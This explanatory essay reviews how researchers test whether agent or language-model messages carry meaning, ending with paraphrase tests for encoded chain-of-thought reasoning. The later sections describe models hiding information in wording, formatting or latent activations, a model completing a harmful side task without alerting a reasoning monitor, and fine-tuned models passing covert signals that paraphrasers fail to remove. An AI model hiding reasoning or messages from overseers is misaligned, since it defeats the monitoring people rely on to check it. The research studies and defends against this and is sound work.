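Researchers look for compositional structure partly because they expect it to help agents describe new combinations. An agent that knows the symbols for blue and for circle should be able to name its first blue circle. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by training agents on 90% of the possible objects and testing them on the rest. Given enough variety in training, the agents generalized almost perfectly. But their accuracy on new objects was almost unrelated to topographic similarity or two other measures of compositionality. At least one measure correlated significantly with accuracy in only four of the 141 settings.

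That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation must reach about 0.8 to pass the 1% threshold. The individual languages are stronger evidence. In games with two attributes of 100 values each, languages with more than 98% accuracy on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

One of these languages used three symbols where two would have been enough. The third symbol alone identified the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was nearly useless by itself, but it resolved the remaining ambiguity about both attributes. An analyst looking for one symbol per attribute would have found most of this code but missed the first symbol's contribution, which the receiver needed.

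Compositional languages did have an advantage with new receivers. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders in that game and trained new receivers. For receivers of the original design, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.79 with accuracy on new objects.

Whether a code is easy to use depends on the task as well as on the code. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote two languages by hand for objects with two attributes, i₁ and i₂, each with 31 values. One language sent the attributes as they were. The other sent

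m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31 and m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31.

The two languages contain the same 961 messages and identify every object, but in the second, neither symbol alone gives any information about either attribute. Objects that share an attribute never share a symbol in the same position, so the language's topographic similarity is slightly negative, at about −0.07.

| What the receiver had to report | Accuracy on new objects, plain code | Accuracy on new objects, mixed code |
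|---|---|---|
| The two attributes | 0.97 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Their difference and sum, as above | 0.06 | 0.97 |

This is the XOR example with larger numbers. The formats carry the same information, but each suits a different task. Topographic similarity measures whether a code matches the attributes the experimenter chose, which may not be the ones that matter for the agents' task.

*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Auersperger and Pecina, 2022) argues that the usual test is too easy because the agents have seen every attribute value in many combinations. In its harder test, one value appeared in only three training examples, and the agents were tested on that value's other combinations. The agents of Chaabouni and colleagues scored 0.00. Agents with a modified design averaged 0.42, and their topographic similarity was 0.83 instead of 0.53. No run with low topographic similarity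 succeeded. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for this kind of generalization but not sufficient.

The comparison changes the agents along with their languages, so it does not isolate the effect of the language. When Auersperger and Pecina gave the original receiver perfectly compositional messages written by hand, it scored only 0.44 on the rare value, so a better language alone would not have been enough for those agents.

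The measure is also disputed. A review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), reports later work that attributes the missing correlation to a flaw in topographic similarity. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that agents' languages are compositional but contain variation that keeps common measures from detecting this. For example, if a sender has several interchangeable symbols for red, two messages about red objects may look unrelated. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a language lacks structure. A high score still needs to be compared with the permuted and untrained baselines.

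### A bottleneck inside a network

Activations have no alphabet to count, but an experimenter can limit their information by compressing them or adding noise. The information bottleneck turns this into a training objective. Let X be the original signal, Y the property of interest and T a compressed version of X. Training minimizes

−I(Y; T) + β I(X; T).

The first term rewards T for predicting Y, and the second penalizes the information T retains about X. A larger β narrows the bottleneck. Neither term can be computed exactly for a large network, so training uses a lower bound on I(Y; T) and an upper bound on I(X; T).

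*Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) applied this to ELMo's activations, with the grammatical structure of the sentence as Y. One version replaced each word's activation with one of 64 tags, which can hold at most 6 bits per word. Across nine languages, the tags kept an average of 71% of the information about part of speech, although training used no part-of-speech labels.

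The other version produced a noisy vector. In eight of the nine languages, a parser that used these vectors was more accurate than one that used the original activations. In English, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.1%. Some of the gain came from adapting the activations to the task, but the bottleneck was still significantly better in six languages than a network that adapted them without adding noise.

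Compression also seemed to remove information that parsing did not need. A classifier predicting a word's stem, such as "play" for "player", was wrong less than 15% of the time with light compression. With moderate compression, it was wrong 66% of the time on ELMo's first contextual layer and 89% on the second.

Of these two versions, the tags support the stronger claim. Six bits cannot distinguish thousands of stems, so no reader could recover them all from the tags. For the noisy vectors, Li and Eisner mention an upper bound of about 50 nats (72 bits) of information per word, which is more than enough to identify a stem. The evidence that the stems disappeared from the vectors is that the classifier failed to recover them, and a stronger reader might succeed. An upper bound on information rules out every reader only if it is lower than the amount a reader would need.

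### Why text is hard to limit

In these games, the experimenter chooses the alphabet, knows how many bits the task takes and controls everything the receiver sees. None of this is true of a language model's written reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, and a passage of 1,000 tokens up to 16,600. Most possible passages would be gibberish, so text that reads normally can carry much less, but still a lot. If each of 30 sentences has two equally natural wordings, the choice of wordings could carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one of a billion messages.

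A concealed message may need only 1 bit, such as whether another model should approve a piece of code. No length limit could exclude that bit and leave room for useful reasoning. Measuring entropy does not solve the problem, because wording also varies for harmless reasons. A model's text also shares the structure of the human language the model learned from, so a high topographic similarity would not show that the words had their ordinary meaning to the intended reader.

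A limit on text also fails if the model's computation can bypass the text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why models write their reasoning down. A model can carry a computation only so far in one step, a limit researchers call its depth. To go further, it writes an intermediate result and reads it back as input.

In a standard transformer, the computation for one token can use activations from earlier tokens, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The text is therefore a bottleneck only for chains of dependent steps longer than the number of layers, which have to pass through written tokens. Even filler text may give a model room for more computation.

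Recurrent depth weakens even this limit. A model with this design runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If an activation has 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, up to 65,536 bits can pass from one run to the next, compared with fewer than 17 in a token. Most of that capacity may go unused, but the number of tokens no longer limits how much intermediate reasoning takes place.

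In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, says the reported technique is called recurrent depth. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist told critics that the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the chief scientist had co-authored a 2025 paper asking developers to report when models reason less in visible text.

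These reports concern how much reasoning Astra can do without writing, not whether it hides a code in what it writes. Shorter reasoning text could reflect unwritten reasoning, a hidden code, or a model that needs fewer steps. A more direct way to measure unwritten reasoning would be to give the model problems that require a known number of dependent steps, forbid it to write before answering, and find the longest chain it can complete.

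## Testing whether the receiver uses the message

Capacity limits how much information a message could contain, and entropy limits how much it does contain, but neither shows that the receiver acts on the message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what another agent does.

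Lowe and colleagues found a case in which agents sent information that no other agent used, even though doing so brings no reward.

### Informative messages that nobody used

Their agents played matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Both agents saw both reward tables. They took turns sending one symbol each and then acted at the same time. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 possible actions, and the alphabets had 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

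With fixed rewards, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When Lowe and colleagues instead drew new rewards every round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict, the messages began to look meaningful. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, was between 0.20 and 0.54 nats, compared with at most 0.016 for random messages. Two other common measures were consistent with this, and a plot of one pair's behaviour seemed to show an agent announcing its next move.

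The researchers then retrained the agents under three altered conditions.

| Speaker consistency (nats) | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each agent sees random symbols instead of the real messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

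Replacing the messages with random symbols made no clear difference to the consistency. No message could then influence anyone, even during training, so usefulness can't explain why the consistency developed.

The consistency arose because each agent used one network to produce both its message and its action. The network's last hidden layer had to separate situations that called for different actions, so an output layer on top of it, even one with random weights, would tend to produce different symbols for different actions. When the message and the action came from separate networks, most of the consistency disappeared.

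The agents also had little reason to use each other's messages. Classifiers predicted an agent's action about as well without its message as with it, because the reward tables already contained most of the relevant information.

### Causal influence of communication

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues change the message and keep the rest of the game fixed:

1. Draw a new game.
2. Compute the probability p(m) that the sender would send each message m in this game.
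3. Give the receiver each message in turn and record the probability p(a | m) that it takes each action a.
4. Average over messages to get the receiver's overall action probabilities, p(a) = Σ p(m) p(a | m).
5. Compute the mutual information between message and action within this game, then average over T games.

The result is the causal influence of communication:

CIC = (1/T) Σ_games Σ_m Σ_a p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)].

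Computing the information within each game matters because pooling games can hide the message's effect. Suppose a sender truthfully announces "left" or "right" with equal probability. In half the games the receiver does best by copying the sender, and in the other half by doing the opposite. Across all games, each action follows each message equally often, so an older measure that pools the games gives zero. Within any one game, the message fully determines the action, and the causal influence is 1 bit. The type of game acts as the key, as in the XOR example.

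The formula gives a score of 0 to a receiver that ignores its messages. The minimum scores that Lowe and colleagues report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, so their scores apparently include a constant that depends on the size of the alphabet. Subtracting it leaves average influences of 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats, so the agents were signalling, but the messages hardly affected what the receivers did. Scores were within 2% of the minimum in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

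The formula can also fail to detect listening. If the sender is certain to choose one symbol in a given game, that game scores 0, even if another symbol would have changed the receiver's action. Giving every possible message equal weight avoids this problem.

### Why removing the channel proves little

Many studies support a claim of communication by showing that agents do worse without a channel. Lazaridou and Baroni object that a channel also adds capacity to the network, which may help the agents learn even if they never use it to communicate.

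Removing the channel after training creates a different problem because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing every message with zeros can reduce performance even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training a second set of agents without a channel. They treat a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence of communication, but the objection about capacity still applies to their comparison.

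Their random-symbol condition avoids both problems, because the agents have the same architecture and were trained on the kind of inputs they receive. In the matrix games, the content of the messages made no measurable difference to average rewards, which were 1.42, 1.60 and 1.13 with random symbols and 1.43, 1.63 and 1.12 with real messages.

### Agents that could describe noise

Even when a receiver relies on the messages, they may not mean what an observer assumes. In the game with pairs of photographs, the sender's symbol has to tell the receiver which one is the target. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) also repeated a harder version, in which the two agents saw different photographs of the same two categories, such as beavers and bayonets. The original researchers had hoped this would force the agents to name categories, and had reported preliminary evidence that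 it did.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested both kinds of agents on all the games and on random noise. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Success rate (%) | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Trained on different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents trained on different photographs did better on noise than on new examples of their own game, even though noise contains no categories to name.

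The agents' activations also suggest that they were not naming categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar every pair of images was in each agent's activations, then correlated these similarities between agents. In successful runs of the easier game, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98. Each agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the image features it had received, which came from a network trained to recognize categories. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in those features and −0.27 in the sender's activations. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the features and 0.94 in the sender's activations.

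As further evidence that the agents were comparing the two images, Bouchacourt and Baroni report that swapping the target changed the sender's most likely symbol in more than 99% of noise pairs. This is less decisive, because a sender that named the target would also usually change its symbol when the target changed. A better test would keep the target and replace the other image, which should affect the symbol if the sender is comparing the images but not if it is naming the target.

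Categories may still have played a part when the agents saw photographs. But these results remove the main reason to think they did, because success in the game can be explained without concepts.

### Information that a network does not need

Inside a network, later layers are the receiver. A probe that reads a property from the activations shows only the equivalent of positive signalling.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks on only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. They trained another set on a random sample of the same size.

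Probes detected tense about equally well whether the model had been trained on the past tense alone or on the mixed sample. For one type of LSTM, probe accuracy was 82.8% in the first case and 82.9% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when probes tested whether the subject or object was singular.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. On the full dataset, starting from random vectors reduced the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, training only on the past tense made little difference to what the probe could detect.

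To remove any remaining link to language, the researchers used an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this useless information, as expected with a narrower bottleneck.

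### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by deleting a property and measuring what happens to the network's behaviour. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier relied on. For a direction w of length 1, each activation h becomes h − (w · h) w.
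3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy on its usual task.

Any large deletion can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. They applied each deletion to BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT then predicted words. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

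| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deleting random directions (%) | Word accuracy after deleting the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
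| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could easily find the boundaries of phrases, but deleting the information about them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. This result covers only linearly readable information in the last layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers reduced its accuracy.

The results for dependency labels are much weaker evidence of use. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30 and removes most information of any kind. In the version with hidden words, the method deleted 820 directions, more than the space contains. Accuracy in that version fell from 57% to 4.67% whether the deleted directions were chosen to remove dependency labels or chosen at random, so the comparison could not show whether BERT used the labels.

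### What the random control can't rule out

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier trained to find one property often relies partly on others correlated with it. Deleting the directions the classifier uses therefore damages those properties too, even when the deletion is small.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for a person's profession and one for their gender. The main network uses only the sign of the profession number. Because the two are correlated in the data, the gender classifier learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting that direction has these effects on two people with the same profession:

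(1, 2) → (−0.32, 0.24)

(1, −2) → (1.6, −1.2)

The first person's profession number has changed sign, so the network now makes a mistake. The network never relied on gender, but the mistake looks like evidence that it did. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier can learn such a slanted direction even when the gender number alone would identify gender perfectly.

Deleting a random direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions would barely affect information about profession. The random control would show little damage, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network used gender. The control rules out general damage from a deletion of that size, but not damage to information correlated with gender.

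Elazar and colleagues partly address this by giving the correct labels back to the network and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%. The recovery is reassuring but not conclusive, because retraining with the labels may also compensate for other losses.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection deletes one direction, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE deletes all linearly readable information about the property while changing the activations less. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting the same number of random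 directions.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random deletion did more harm than deleting the property in two of the three cases. With the gentler methods, random deletion did almost no harm, while deleting the property still reduced accuracy. The gentler methods therefore give better evidence that BERT uses grammatical information, although the effects are much smaller. Correlated information remains a problem, because the average activations for two labels can also differ in ways unrelated to grammar.

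### Messages between language models

Some recent systems let language models exchange activations instead of text. One, LatentMAS, gives the receiver the sender's key-value cache, the stored activations that a transformer reuses as it generates text. Its developers attribute its gains to the "latent thoughts" in the cache.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiver uses the message by replacing its cache with a normal cache from a different question.

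In one test, only the sender saw four made-up facts, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it scored 23 to 25%, about the same as guessing. With a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the correct answer to that other question, so the receiver was clearly reading the content.

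On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, the message's content hardly mattered. For Qwen3 models, the right cache and a mismatched one gave average scores within 2.8 percentage points of each other, a margin based on the gain the system's developers had reported. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4. An experimenter who had only removed the message would have attributed almost 15 points to communication.

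Comparing accuracy with and without messages can also miss a receiver's use of their content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that adding messages from the same system lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 1.00 point. Messages from another problem lowered it by 6.17 points, so having the right content made a difference of 5.17 points. That difference is larger than Cheng and colleagues' results allow for similar problems, but the studies used different settings. Cheng and colleagues' study is the better guide to the size of the effect because it tested 500 problems with five random seeds, while Zhang and Emu tested 100 with three.

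Using mismatched messages as the baseline can also exaggerate how much communication helps. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, trained a channel between two models that each had half the evidence for a science question. The receiver scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. The 34-point difference between right and wrong messages is strong evidence that the receiver uses them, but only 8.2 points come from the right messages helping, and the other 25.8 come from the wrong messages misleading the receiver.

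### The order of tests

The tests build on one another, so it usually makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Correlation: check whether the signal predicts the property better than the baselines do.
2. Intervention: change the message or delete the property, keep everything else fixed, and see whether behaviour changes.
3. Matched random intervention: make an equally large change that lacks the relevant content, and compare the effects.

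The last step is necessary because almost any change to a model's input can alter its output. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a message from an unrelated question changed between 4% and 30% of a receiver's answers.

The same comparison applies to steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used a direction meant to switch a Qwen model from English to Chinese. This direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while a random direction of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports steering and deletion without a random control, so it treats its evidence of use as preliminary.

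A random intervention also has to be strong enough to make the comparison fair. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting a direction associated with derailed responses reduced their number from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 and from 23 to 5 in another. Deleting a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses, even though it affected the model enough to change the wording of most responses.

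A random direction can also be too disruptive, because it may push activations into a region the model never normally uses. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) therefore adds a second control, which replaces the chosen direction with the directions of 20 other features from the same sparse autoencoder and keeps the change the same size. If the chosen feature has a larger effect than these other features, unnatural activations are a less likely explanation for the difference.

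## Rewriting the reasoning text: paraphrase tests

A paraphrase test rewrites a model's chain of thought in different words with the same meaning, then checks whether the text is still as useful. For example, if a model stores an intermediate result in its choice between a numbered and a bulleted list, a paraphrase that changes the lists should lower its accuracy. Deleting the reasoning, or replacing it with reasoning about another problem, is a poor test for such a code because the model will usually fail whether or not the text contained one.

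Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview cites a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues for the term "encoded reasoning". Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing as a defence the same year. Anwar and colleagues describe this defence as having an independent model rewrite a text before passing it on, so that a message hidden in the wording does not reach the reader. Later work used paraphrasing as a measurement.

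### Retraining on paraphrased reasoning

The most direct test would be to paraphrase the reasoning while the model is still writing it. A second model would rewrite each paragraph before the first model continued, so the first model could never build on its own wording. In 2025 Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this in exploratory experiments and found that it distracted the model. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewriting, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing would therefore be weak evidence that the reasoning contained a code.

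Roger's main experiment avoided the distraction by training new models on the paraphrased text:

1. Collect 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This version had already gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers and is where a code would be most likely to develop.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each piece. Its instructions included rules for standardizing the style, and its choice of words was partly random.
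3. Take two copies of the base model, the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from before reinforcement learning. Fine-tune one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems, let each write its own reasoning, and compare their accuracy.

If the original wording contained a useful code and the paraphrases did not, the copy trained on the originals should do better. On 1,500 attempts at MATH problems, the two copies scored almost the same. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They were much less accurate overall, but training on originals rather than paraphrases again made little difference.

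Roger removed both versions of a text when the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened about a tenth of the time. This filter excludes paraphrases that drop large parts of the argument, but not those with smaller errors. In one published example, the model correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then double-checked it. The paraphraser kept the check but put a statement before it that the result was wrong, and also changed a value of exactly 1/2 to "about" 1/2. The near-equal scores suggest that such errors did little harm, but the errors show that the paraphraser changed more than the wording.

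In a second version, Roger cut each text into chunks and had the paraphraser rewrite them separately, with slightly different instructions. The model trained on these texts did slightly worse. Separate rewriting makes the style less consistent within a text, which could destroy more of a code but could also make the text harder to learn from. Roger did not apply the length filter to this version and notes that its real disadvantage is therefore slightly larger than the measured one.

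All the reasoning came from runs that allowed the model to think at length. The experiment did not cover models under strong pressure to be brief, and that pressure would favor packing more information into the wording.

### Empty text, filler and missing words

Two other controls tested how much the reasoning helped. Roger fine-tuned one model to answer after an empty reasoning text and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, and Roger estimated that having reasoning at all improved performance by more than 50 percentage points.

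The counting control tests whether reasoning helps only because extra tokens, even meaningless ones, let a model do more computation. In the weaker model used for this comparison, counting was no better than answering directly, so the benefit of the reasoning came from its content. The result is less informative about models trained with reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to use filler in a way that fine-tuning on examples does not.

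Roger also deleted random words from the training texts, on the theory that a fragile code would not survive. In the one model tested, deleting 5% of words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more. This drop alone is weak evidence of a code, because damaged text is hard to learn from even without one. Comparing the drop for the originals with the drop for the paraphrases is more useful. If only the originals contained a fragile code, deleting words should have lowered accuracy more for them, but Roger found no significant difference.

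### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since applied the procedure to newer models and reported the results in its system cards, the safety reports released with each model. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have published tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

| Model tested | Reasoning texts | Paraphraser | Test problems |
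|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early version | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 with new instructions | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, as for Opus 4.6 | Internal mathematics benchmark |

In each case, the models trained on originals and paraphrases had very similar accuracy. The text of the Mythos Preview card gives no scores, but *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, gives scores read from the card's chart. The models trained on original and paraphrased reasoning scored about 0.864 to 0.866, and a model trained on empty reasoning scored 0.163. If those readings are right, training on the reasoning raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points, and paraphrasing the reasoning changed accuracy by about 0.2 points.

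AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students, has only 30 problems. Anthropic had each model answer every problem 16 times, but a gap of two or three points would still be hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also changed the paraphraser's instructions for Opus 4.6 and says it now repeats large chunks of the original less often. The earlier results, including those for Opus 4.5, therefore came from a paraphraser that left more of the wording intact.

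Anthropic draws two conclusions in the cards. The first is that information lost in paraphrasing contributed little to accuracy, which the scores directly support. The second is that humans can probably understand most of the information a model uses in its mathematical reasoning, which follows only if the paraphraser destroys whatever a human reader would miss. Anthropic called this second conclusion "very likely" for Opus 4.5 and only "likely" for the two later models.

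For all three models, Anthropic used reasoning from a version that had completed most but not all of its reinforcement learning. It expects a code would develop gradually, so the final models should behave similarly. The restriction to mathematics without tools is a more important limitation, because a model solving such problems has little reason to hide anything. In another test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4 to 5% of attempts, and at high reasoning budgets its advantage over earlier models came from keeping the side task out of its written reasoning. The paraphrase test was not designed to explain how a model does this. Anthropic cautions that a model without encoded reasoning may still fail to write down what a monitor needs to know.

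Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) have no separate section for the paraphrase test. A new result for Mythos 5 would be especially useful, because Anthropic describes its reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### When a paraphrase keeps the code

A paraphrase can change every sentence and still preserve a code. Suppose a model writes a numbered list whenever an intermediate result is even and a bulleted list whenever it is odd, and the two are equally common. The format then carries 1 bit. What remains after paraphrasing depends on how the paraphraser treats lists:

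| What the paraphraser does | Bits left in the format |
|---|---|
| Turns numbered lists into bulleted ones, and the reverse | 1 |
| Turns every list into a bulleted one | 0 |
| Chooses each format at random | 0 |
| Keeps the format four times in five and otherwise chooses at random | 0.53 |

The first paraphraser changes every list but preserves all the information, because its rule is reversible. Standardizing destroys the code by giving both messages the same format, and randomizing destroys it by making the format independent of the result. The last paraphraser's output has the wrong format one time in ten, so the format is as informative as the unreliable copy of a coin flip described earlier.

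The first case is a serious problem when a new model is trained on the swapped texts, because that model will learn the swapped code and do just as well. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning as it writes would detect the code, because a model that already knew the original code would misread every swapped list. Roger's procedure avoids the distraction of paraphrasing during reasoning, but it lets the new model adapt to whatever the paraphraser produces.

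Repetition also helps a code survive. If the model used the same format in five lists, and the last paraphraser treated each list independently, a reader who chose the most common format would recover the bit 99% of the time. The paraphraser could then remove much of the information in each list and have almost no effect on what the whole text conveys.

Roger acknowledged that it is unclear where the paraphraser falls between these cases, but saw two signs that it did more than swap one wording for another. The paraphrases looked more standardized than the originals, and random sampling made them vary visibly. A critic replied that a paraphraser is more likely to apply a consistent rule when it rewrites a whole text at once than when it rewrites separate chunks, and that a consistent rule would leave a code learnable. On that view, the chunked version is the stricter test, and its slightly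 lower accuracy might mean that it removed a code, but the less consistent style is an equally plausible explanation.

### How much encoding a small gap allows

Even an imperfect paraphraser can put a limit on encoded reasoning if it removes a known share of it. Let E be the accuracy that a code adds for the model trained on original texts, r the share of that contribution that paraphrasing removes, and g the observed gap between the two models. If paraphrasing has no other effect,

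g = r × E, and so E = g / r.

Roger would have been very surprised if the paraphrases had broken less than 20% of the links between wording and content. If r is at least 0.2, the code contributes at most five times the gap. Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4. Reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50 points, so the code would account for less than a seventh of the benefit.

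The argument depends heavily on the size of the gap. Roger said that a gap of about 5 points in a new model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, encoding could then contribute 25 points, or half of the 50.

The bound also multiplies sampling error by five. Suppose both models were right about 80% of the time and the 1,500 attempts were independent. The 95% interval around a gap of 1.4 points would extend about 2.9 points in each direction, so the true gap could be as large as 4.3 points, which would raise the bound to about 21. Testing both models on the same problems narrows the interval somewhat, but the bound would still be above 7.

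Roger also noted that the first steps of reasoning may help far more than later ones. If a few plain sentences provide 40 of the 50 points, a code worth 7 points would account for most of the remaining 10. Comparing the bound with the full 50 points would then understate the code's importance.

The weakest part of the argument is the value of r. Roger estimated how many links between wording and content the paraphraser broke, but the formula needs the share of the code's usefulness that the paraphraser removed. In the example with five lists, the paraphraser chose a new format at random for 20% of the lists and removed less than 2% of the reader's advantage over guessing. If r were that low, a gap of 1.4 points would be compatible with a contribution of more than 70 points, so the bound would exclude nothing.

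A smaller gap makes the value of r less important. For Mythos Preview, a gap of 0.2 points would limit the code's contribution to 1 point if r is 20%, and to 4 points if r is 5%. The limit would reach 20 points or more only if r were about 1% or less. These figures ignore sampling error, but they suggest that a fragile code in the wording did not contribute much to the model's mathematical reasoning.

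### Six planted signals

Anwar and colleagues planted known signals in text to test whether paraphrasing removes a code. In their loan task, a language model summarizes an application and then, in a separate step, decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. The correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summaries did not mention. Financial facts predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time.

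The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to signal nationality in its summaries and to read the signal when making decisions. They did this separately for six signals. Two were in the formatting, two in the choice of words or grammar, and two in the meaning of the text. Before any paraphrasing, the model made the right decision every time with all six signals.

They then had the original Qwen model paraphrase 1,000 new summaries for each signal. They used mild instructions adapted from Roger's and aggressive instructions that told the model to disrupt every possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The same model also compared 100 summaries of each kind with their paraphrases to judge how often paraphrasing had damaged the content.

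| How the summary signalled nationality | Decision accuracy (%), mild / aggressive | Damaged summaries (%), mild / aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100 / 61 | 2 / 12 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96 / 74 | 4 / 12 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84 / 38 | 5 / 24 |
| Active or passive voice | 50 / 52 | 0 / 16 |
| Neutral summary, or one raising invented risks | 100 / 95 | 3 / 19 |
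| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 / 100 | 6 / 14 |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one signal, the choice between active and passive voice. The other five remained largely readable. The aggressive paraphraser greatly weakened all the signals in formatting and wording, but hardly affected those in the meaning.

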